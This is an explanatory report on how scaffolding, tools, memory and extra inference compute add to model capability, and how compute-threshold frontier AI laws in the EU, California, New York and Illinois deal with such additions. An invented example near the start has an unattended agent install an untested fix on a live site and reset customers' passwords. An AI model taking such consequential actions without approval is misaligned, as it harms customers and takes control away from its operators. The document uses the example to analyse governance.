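# Agentic scaffolding, tool access and autonomy in frontier AI statutes

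## What is added to a model after training, and where can a law take notice of it?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted such laws, and legislators in each place identified the models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. After training, developers and customers surround the model with software, connect it to other programs and let it work for hours without supervision. These additions can greatly affect what the model gets done, but most of them change neither the weights nor the operation count.

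### From one answer to a night of unattended work

Suppose some customers of a small company cannot log in, and an engineer wants a model to find and fix the fault. In the simplest arrangement, the engineer pastes a file of code and the error message into a text box, and the model answers once. The answer may be right, but the model has only one file of the code and cannot run the program. If the fix fails, the engineer has to describe the failure and ask again.

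The first addition is a command line, the text window through which programmers operate a computer. A language model only produces text, so tool access requires a separate program that picks out the model's requests for action, carries them out and returns the results. A loop then lets this exchange continue without an engineer in between. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle in Codex, the company's coding product. The model gets a request, calls a tool, receives the result, revises its plan and repeats these steps until it has a final response.

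One request to fix a bug in the login code can lead Codex to open several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, test again, fix a style error and test once more before saving the change. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar repair. The model supplies the reasoning at each step, while the surrounding software, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, executes the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and decides when to stop. A model together with its scaffolding and tools is an agent. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness is not tied to any one model, so a company can replace either the model or the harness and keep the other.

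A long repair is also limited by the model's context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) included in a call. The context is finite, and the model works only from what is in it at each call, so anything else is lost to the model unless the scaffolding has stored it. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up from its European conference, describes an arrangement for large programming jobs in which an opening session creates a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and marks that show which tests pass, all of which persist. In the login case, the progress file might record that the fault affects only older accounts and that two repairs have already failed. The model can then read the file in a later session and continue the work, with no change to its weights.

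Several copies of the model can also work at once. This takes no new training, because each generation of text already uses its own copy of the trained model, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. The scaffolding could have one copy search the database, another review recent changes to the code, and a third try to break any repair the others propose. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists independent verification among the things long-running agents need besides a capable model.

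So far the engineer has approved every command. Now the engineer changes a setting to let the agent run commands without approval, and goes home. By morning the agent has tried eleven repairs, installed one on the live site and reset some customers' passwords, which a person at the keyboard might well have stopped. Changing that one setting has greatly increased the agent's autonomy, meaning how many steps it takes without a person's approval and how consequential those steps are.

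The developer's file of weights is bit-for-bit identical in the afternoon and the next morning. But the scaffolding around it has grown, and so has inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model on a task. The number of calls to the model has risen from one at the start to perhaps thousands by the end of the night.

### Enhancements that change the weights and enhancements that do not

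All techniques that raise a model's performance after its initial training are usually called post-training enhancements. The term covers two quite different things, and the difference matters for legal purposes.

Some enhancements involve further training. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as fault reports paired with good repairs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts (for example, by checking whether the tests pass), and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both use training compute, though traditionally not much. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of the compute of the main training run. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model. These 2024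 figures may not hold for a model whose developer relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

Scaffolding, tools, memory files and additional inference compute do not change a model's weights or add to its training compute, however much computing power they use. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that in widely used systems the cumulative compute for inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A popular model may therefore do most of its computing after its training compute has been counted.

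Tool use can involve both training and additions made afterward. A developer can train a model to operate a browser well, which changes the weights, and can also connect the model to a browser, which does not. Companies often release the two together, so a customer who sees the product improve cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

The same weakness may also be fixable in either the scaffolding or the model's weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Anthropic's engineers dealt with this by adding context resets to the scaffolding. The company warns that such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, which become outdated as models improve. An ability that depends on scaffolding this year may be in the weights next year. A rule that distinguishes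 between the two can thus treat two products differently even though their users would notice no difference.

### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The threshold in the three US state laws is 10^26, so a developer would need roughly 530,000 such chips for a week, or 10,000 for a year, all running at full rated speed. The European threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25.

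A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law covers a model or presumes it to be risky. The argument for using one starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. These relationships are imprecise, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* objects that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can drift from its purpose. In particular, better algorithms allow developers to build highly capable models below a fixed threshold.

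The reasons for using compute despite this are mostly practical. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can check it, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. A developer who evades the threshold by training with less compute generally gets a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Capability tests would track risk more closely, but Heim and Koessler consider them too hard to carry out, and available too late, to serve as a first filter. They recommend using the threshold only to identify models for scrutiny, and basing the developer's required precautions on the results.

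California's legislature wrote much the same preferences into its statute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

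These preferences conflict with any attempt to account for scaffolding and tools, because a figure that a developer can know before release cannot reflect what a customer will attach to the model six months later. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they still advised regulators to count only the main training run. They argued that scaling laws describe that run, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that many downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so it would have to be measured again each time. These reasons concern measurement and leave open whether the uncounted additions are dangerous.

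### The four laws

- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*; its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026.
- California SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: in force since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
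- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act: signed in December 2025, amended on 27 March 2026 and, as the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White write, effective on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: signed on 6 July 2026 and effective on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

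The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train one. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. The European category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, using more than 10^25 operations in training creates a presumption that a model belongs to this category, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

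### Three places where an addition can matter

The engineer's overnight agent could come to a law's notice at three points.

One place a law can take notice of these additions is in its definition of which models it covers. The state laws already cover a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whatever is added to it. For a model that took fewer, the question is whether the agent's loop, memory file or hours of unattended operation can make it a frontier model anyway.

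A law can also take notice of additions through the event that creates a new duty for a model already covered. In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Suppose a developer releases a covered model as a chatbot in the spring, then gives it a command line and permission to run all night in the autumn. The model is clearly still covered and its weights are the same, but whether the autumn release is a substantially modified version that needs a new report is open to argument.

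The last is the incident that a developer must report to the authorities. Whether an event qualifies can depend partly on how the agent was working at the time. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's on this point. One kind of reportable incident involves very large harm from a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A few unwanted password resets fall far short of that level of harm. But permission to continue unattended, which adds no operations to the training count, could be decisive in a graver case.

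A law may apply at one of these points and not at another. A developer might add tools to a covered model without having to publish anything, and then have to report what the agent did with them. It might also publish a full report on a modified version that never harms anyone. But the mandatory duties in the state laws apply only to frontier models and their developers. If an agent built on a smaller model did the same damage as one built on a frontier model, its developer would not have to report it under these statutes, though California and Illinois encourage such reports.

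A frontier model inside an agent is still a frontier model, and its developer still has to report a qualifying incident. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that products such as Codex and Claude Cowork are agentic systems and not frontier models, and concludes that model-level regulation will not cover them. That is largely right as a statement about definitions, but it does not mean that agents escape the law altogether. The company that built the agent may not be the model's developer, however, and under the New York act a company that only builds applications on other companies' models is not a frontier developer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

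## How much capability do scaffolding and tools add to the same model?

The engineer's overnight agent got further than the chat window, but the example is invented, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the scaffolding. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that when a modest model works in a loop with tools and a memory, "the capability resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". If so, a law that counts only training operations misses a large part of what makes an agent capable.

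Researchers can measure how much scaffolding and tools add by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the software around it or its token limit. The gains they found range from undetectable to nearly 48 percentage points. Much of that spread depends on which setup they used as the baseline.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the enhancements of the time and sorted them into five kinds:

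- Tool enhancements teach a model to use other software, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements generate several candidate answers and pick one.
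- Data enhancements produce more or better examples for fine-tuning.

Prompting and scaffolding do not change a model's weights, but the tool and data enhancements in the review relied on fine-tuning, which does. Choosing among candidate solutions often required a second model, fine-tuned to rate them.

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge quiz are different improvements, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model's score as much as an enhancement does. If a model trained with compute C reaches a given score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

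C′ is hard to measure directly because nobody trains a series of large models just to find it. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, looking for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model still performs worse.

One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, compared with about 1.5 × 10^22 for the model underlying Toolformer. The ratio is 20.7, so they put the gain at more than 20. The fine-tuning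 used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues' main example of pure scaffolding is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). The model writes code, tests it, reflects on what failed and continues from the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. By that estimate, LATS improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have, without changing the model's weights. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement a simpler program with the same inference compute would have achieved.

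Most of the gains in the review were above 5 and some were above 20, the same range that Heim and Koessler cited when they advised regulators to count only the main training run. Each gain is specific to a benchmark. Toolformer's was more than 20 on factual questions, more than 7 on another set of questions, and about 1 (no improvement) on translation, even though it could call a translator. Toolformer was also built on GPT-J, which had different developers and training data from GPT-3, so part of the ratio may reflect a difference between the two model families.

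Another problem is that the estimates are old. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they re-estimated its benefit with more recent models. They also did not know how far the gains add up when a developer combines several enhancements.

The measure is undefined for some tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that used GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and send instructions to laboratory equipment. A model that can only produce text cannot operate the equipment, however much compute was used to train it, so there is no C′ to estimate. The effect of tool access is also easiest to see in cases like this.

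### The same weights in a different scaffold

Newer benchmarks allow more direct comparisons, because researchers often run one model in several scaffolds. Many use the SWE-bench family, in which an agent must fix a real problem in a software project's code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks, done at a command line. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects such results, and *SpatialBench* (2025) adds a case from biology, in which the agent must analyse data on where molecules are located in tissue.

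| Model | Tasks | Change of scaffold | Score (%) | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL (standardised) to Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 45.9 to 55.4 | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent (a research scaffold) to xAI's own | 58.6 to 72–75 | 14–16 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Before and after automated optimisation | 69.7 to 77.0 | 7.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
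| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 34 to 68 | 34 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SpatialBench | Basic scaffold to Claude Code | 38.4 to 48.1 | 9.7 | *SpatialBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SpatialBench | Basic scaffold to one built for the field | 38.4 to 61.7 | 23.3 | *SpatialBench* |

These differences are large by the standards of the field. With the SEAL scaffold, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Moving Opus 4.5 into Claude Code raised its score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of those six.

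The 34-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which also recorded gaps of 34 points for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These gaps are between SWE-agent, a scaffold built to repair software, and HAL Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold. They show how much of a model's capability an unsuitable scaffold can hide, but they are a poor estimate of what a customer would gain by improving a scaffold that already works.

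On SpatialBench, the gains came mainly from multi-step tasks that involved programming. This fits the usual account that scaffolding helps by organising a model's work across steps, since a one-step question leaves little to organise.

Results on web research and general assistance also vary a good deal. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace, who specified the analysis in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents use the code from published research to reproduce its results. On OnlineMind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, it was 0.151 (uncertainty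 interval 0.004 to 0.577), which suggests that the choice of scaffold can change which model scores highest on such tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. A scaffold may therefore enable a model to do a particular dangerous task even if its average score stays the same.

### Competent scaffolds are hard to tell apart

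The evidence that scaffolding adds little mostly compares one good scaffold with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three coding scaffolds, Pi, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. But Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

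Across the 642 tasks that every run attempted, the task explained 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

Elaborate scaffolds have no clear advantage over simple ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists SWE-bench scores of 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal, and 77.6% for OpenHands, a full-featured framework, both running Anthropic's Opus models. Adding tools can also lower an agent's success rate. In one case that Zhang and colleagues cite, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

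The most careful test of commercial products comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR usually runs models in its own scaffolds, such as ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Sceptics had asked whether commercial products, with far more engineering behind them, would give much longer horizons.

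METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a more complicated METR scaffold. METR then resampled the results many times and counted how often Claude Code beat ReAct and how often Codex beat Triframe. Equal scaffolds would each win about half the time. Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

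METR also checked whether the token budget had limited the products' results. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

The test has limits. People normally use both products interactively, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input, and METR thought small changes to the products could make them moderately better. Time horizons are also so imprecise that the test could easily miss a moderate real difference between scaffolds. In a separate note, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

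In the table, Claude Code raised the same model's score by nearly ten points on SWE-bench Pro and on SpatialBench, but it made no measurable difference on METR's tasks. METR had tested scaffolds on practice tasks beforehand, and it gave each model the same token budget in its own scaffold as in the commercial product. Zhang and colleagues don't list budgets beside their scores, so some of the gain they report may come from a longer run or a weaker baseline.

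The same issue affects Zhang and colleagues' broader thesis that, on long tasks, the choice of harness (their word for scaffolding) often matters at least as much as the choice between comparable frontier models. They compare the variance in scores across harnesses with the variance across models.

The variance between scaffolds depends on which scaffolds are compared. It is large if they include a generalist scaffold that halves a model's score on software repair, and it nearly disappears if they are limited to three competent coding scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues accept that an experiment testing several models, each in several scaffolds, could refute their claim. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes close to that experiment for software repair, and in its results the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of scaffold.

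### More tokens for the same agent

A developer can also leave the scaffold alone and let the agent work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied this in most detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, took six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They put all six in the same simple ReAct-style loop and made five attempts at each task under each condition. They then compared the score at the budget that published tests typically allow with the score at a much larger one:

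| Tasks | Token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains for mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the table's comparison starts at token budgets that are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement occurs below the table's starting budgets.

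In cybersecurity, performance keeps improving up to larger token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Runs at the 50 million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

The effect on time horizons is larger still. AISI uses a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened that horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

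Returns still diminish, because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, gaining the first five points would take 2 million extra tokens, while gaining five more after 50 million would take another 50 million.

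McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit answers repeatedly, which raised scores by 6.4 points (FrontierMath) to 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam), depending on the benchmark. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because models received feedback on whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and in all runs they earned full credit if any of their answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it.

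Someone using a model on a question with no known answer has neither advantage and has to choose among the candidates. Programmers can choose more easily because they can often run tests. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models tended to keep a correct solution once they had found one.

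### One agent or several

Some scaffolds, such as Triframe, use the extra tokens to run additional copies of the model. Before each action in Triframe, one copy gives strategic advice, others propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex uses a single loop, so METR's test of GPT-5 in the two scaffolds was in part a comparison of several copies working together with one working alone. Triframe did better more often, but the difference was not significant. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in the simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which suggests that how much the additional copies help depends on the model.

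Zhang and colleagues report that giving the main agent a single helper, a code-search subagent called WarpGrep, raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models. The rest of the scaffold stayed the same, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons available.

Another option is to run separate attempts in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues used a fixed number of tokens for either one long attempt or several shorter ones. Parallel attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They helped least where the agent had to build up changes in a working environment, because several partly finished attempts do not complete the task.

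### Training gets into the measurement

Experiments that hold a model's weights fixed can still mislead, because developers also train models to use the tools they provide. A command line helps little if the model has not been trained to write valid commands and respond to error messages, yet experimenters attribute the whole gain to tool access.

In AISI's cyber tests, older and newer models had the same type of scaffold and the same large token budgets, but the newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI concluded that the ability to use a long run depends on the model, but added that it could not precisely separate the contributions of model and scaffold. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now continue to improve with more compute per task than they ever used on a single task in training. For such a model, the training budgets do not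 show where the gains from a longer run will stop.

Developers may also train a model for a particular scaffold. METR chose GPT-5 for its Codex test and noted that GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI trained for coding, might use Codex much better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a fully automated test by offering further help, although no user was present. Testing a model in a new scaffold therefore measures how well the two fit together as well as the quality of the scaffold.

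Training can also make a scaffold's contribution unnecessary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold added about 24 points.

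A likely explanation is that the newer models find the relevant files, check their edits and recover from errors without the special procedures that older ones needed. But scores near 75% leave less room for scaffolds to affect the result, and the later range includes scores from two models.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolding redundant. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than simply removing them. Automated optimisation also still raised the score of GPT-5.4, already a strong model, by 7.3 points. They argue that a model never has direct access to the state of its task, only to what the scaffolding places in its context. However capable the model becomes, some program has to determine what to store, what to show and when to retry. That seems right, but it does not follow that the choice between two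 competent programs will continue to make a large difference to scores.

Experimenters can reduce the confusion by recording which decisions the software makes and which it leaves to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does this with three levels of scaffolding. With the most scaffolding, the software performs every critical step and the model fills in templates. Average scores are highest at this level, and differences between models disappear. At the middle level, the software handles the mechanical work, and the model decides whether to retry or skip a step after a fault. With the least scaffolding, the model does everything, including submitting the final records, and the differences reappear. The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on the level.

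### How long a task can agents now complete?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that frontier models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

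On the earlier tasks, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 16-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. It does not mean that the agent works unattended for that long, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

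The trend in these measurements reflects the progress of whole agents rather than scaffolding alone, because the weights, the training in tool use and sometimes the scaffold all change from one model to the next. METR usually tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a suitable scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. Better scaffolding probably accounts for a small part of the rise, since Claude Code and Codex made little difference to METR's results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but nobody has tested this by running the newest models in the scaffolds of early 2025.

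Progress is also slower where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that, for the update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The gains by type of task

For software repair, the evidence supports a large benefit from giving a model a basic loop with a command line, and a much smaller one from refining that loop. A current model's score usually changes by a few points between competent coding scaffolds, though there are exceptions such as Inkling. There is no good estimate of how much the basic loop adds, because nearly all of these experiments start with a model that can already run code.

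A larger token budget has the strongest effect in cybersecurity, where it makes the same model's time horizon several times longer. AISI used the same type of scaffold throughout those tests, so they don't show how much a better scaffold would add. More tokens also raise scores on difficult mathematics and expert questions, by around 12 points on average, though the gain varies widely between models.

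Scaffolding can improve results most on web tasks and in specialised fields. The 28-point gain on GAIA and the 23-point gain on SpatialBench both came from changing the software around a fixed model. General-purpose scaffolds may fit such work poorly, and there may be less training data for it than for programming. If so, these gains could shrink as developers train models on more of this work, as happened with software repair.

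Agents gain less from long runs on tasks where they can't reliably check their work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on HealthBench from 16,000 to 10 million, the score rose by 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can test its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

Scaffolding can also affect whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on cases about banking conduct, with 156 cases for each combination. Average accuracy ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next scored 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy and 93.6% when the scaffold included a reviewer. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference.

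## Can a model below the compute threshold be raised to the level of models above it?

The gains described so far come from comparing a model with itself. A compute threshold separates different models, so it also matters whether a model below the threshold can match one above it when given enough inference compute. On current estimates this is possible for some tasks, and ten times the usual inference compute may be enough for a model that falls only a little short. But anyone who has a larger model can give it the extra compute too, and the dispute about thresholds is largely about how reassuring that is.

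### How inference compute replaces training compute

The simplest method is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a programming problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A better-trained model might solve it on the first attempt, so the 500 attempts substitute for some additional training.

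The formula also explains why the gains level off. After 500 attempts, further attempts add almost nothing on that problem. On a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts raise the chance of success only to 0.1%, and if the model never produces the right answer, no number of attempts will help.

Sampling also depends on a checker that can pick the right answer out of hundreds of candidates. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses this selection step in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra inference compute helped more than extra training when the judge scoring the answers was good and the task was easy enough, but its advantage shrank as the task became harder.

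A model can make one long attempt instead of many, writing out intermediate steps, noticing errors and changing course. Developers now train "reasoning" models to do this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for such models on certain science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from the extra training, which changes the weights.

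Search combines the two, exploring many partial solutions and continuing with the promising ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Without search, the final model was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. With search, which called the model thousands of times to look ahead, it was rated 5,185, far above any human player. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won.

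### Estimates of the exchange rate

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training a developer can save this way. They start from a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion. The compute such a model needs to produce a token then grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, and for a model trained with 10^24 operations it is around 10^11. They count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above that baseline:

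- For most tasks, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute saves about 2 in training compute, after which performance usually stops improving.
- For mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute saves 3 to 4 in training compute.

The figures come from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson for the research group Epoch AI. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with results from AlphaCode, a 2022 programming model, and from a 2024 study of repeated sampling. In one, ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute, and in the other, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. This evidence largely predates reasoning models, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure the trade-off between training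 and inference compute.

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 estimate uses newer models. Ruiloba Portilla produced it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international agreement with much lower thresholds than today's. The estimate groups public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with around 10^25 operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while the best trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

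Ruiloba Portilla concludes that using one order of magnitude less compute in training requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more in inference. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase in operations is probably even lower, since a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and performs fewer operations per token.

These estimates are fairly close. A ratio of 1.4 to 1 means that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord's first paper on this, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), uses the same rule of thumb, with a range of 0.5 to 1. Ord relies partly on the same 2023 analysis as Pistillo and Villalobos, so only Ruiloba Portilla's figure adds new data. Ruiloba Portilla's study left out repeated sampling, so it does not test the largest savings,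 which are in mathematics and coding.

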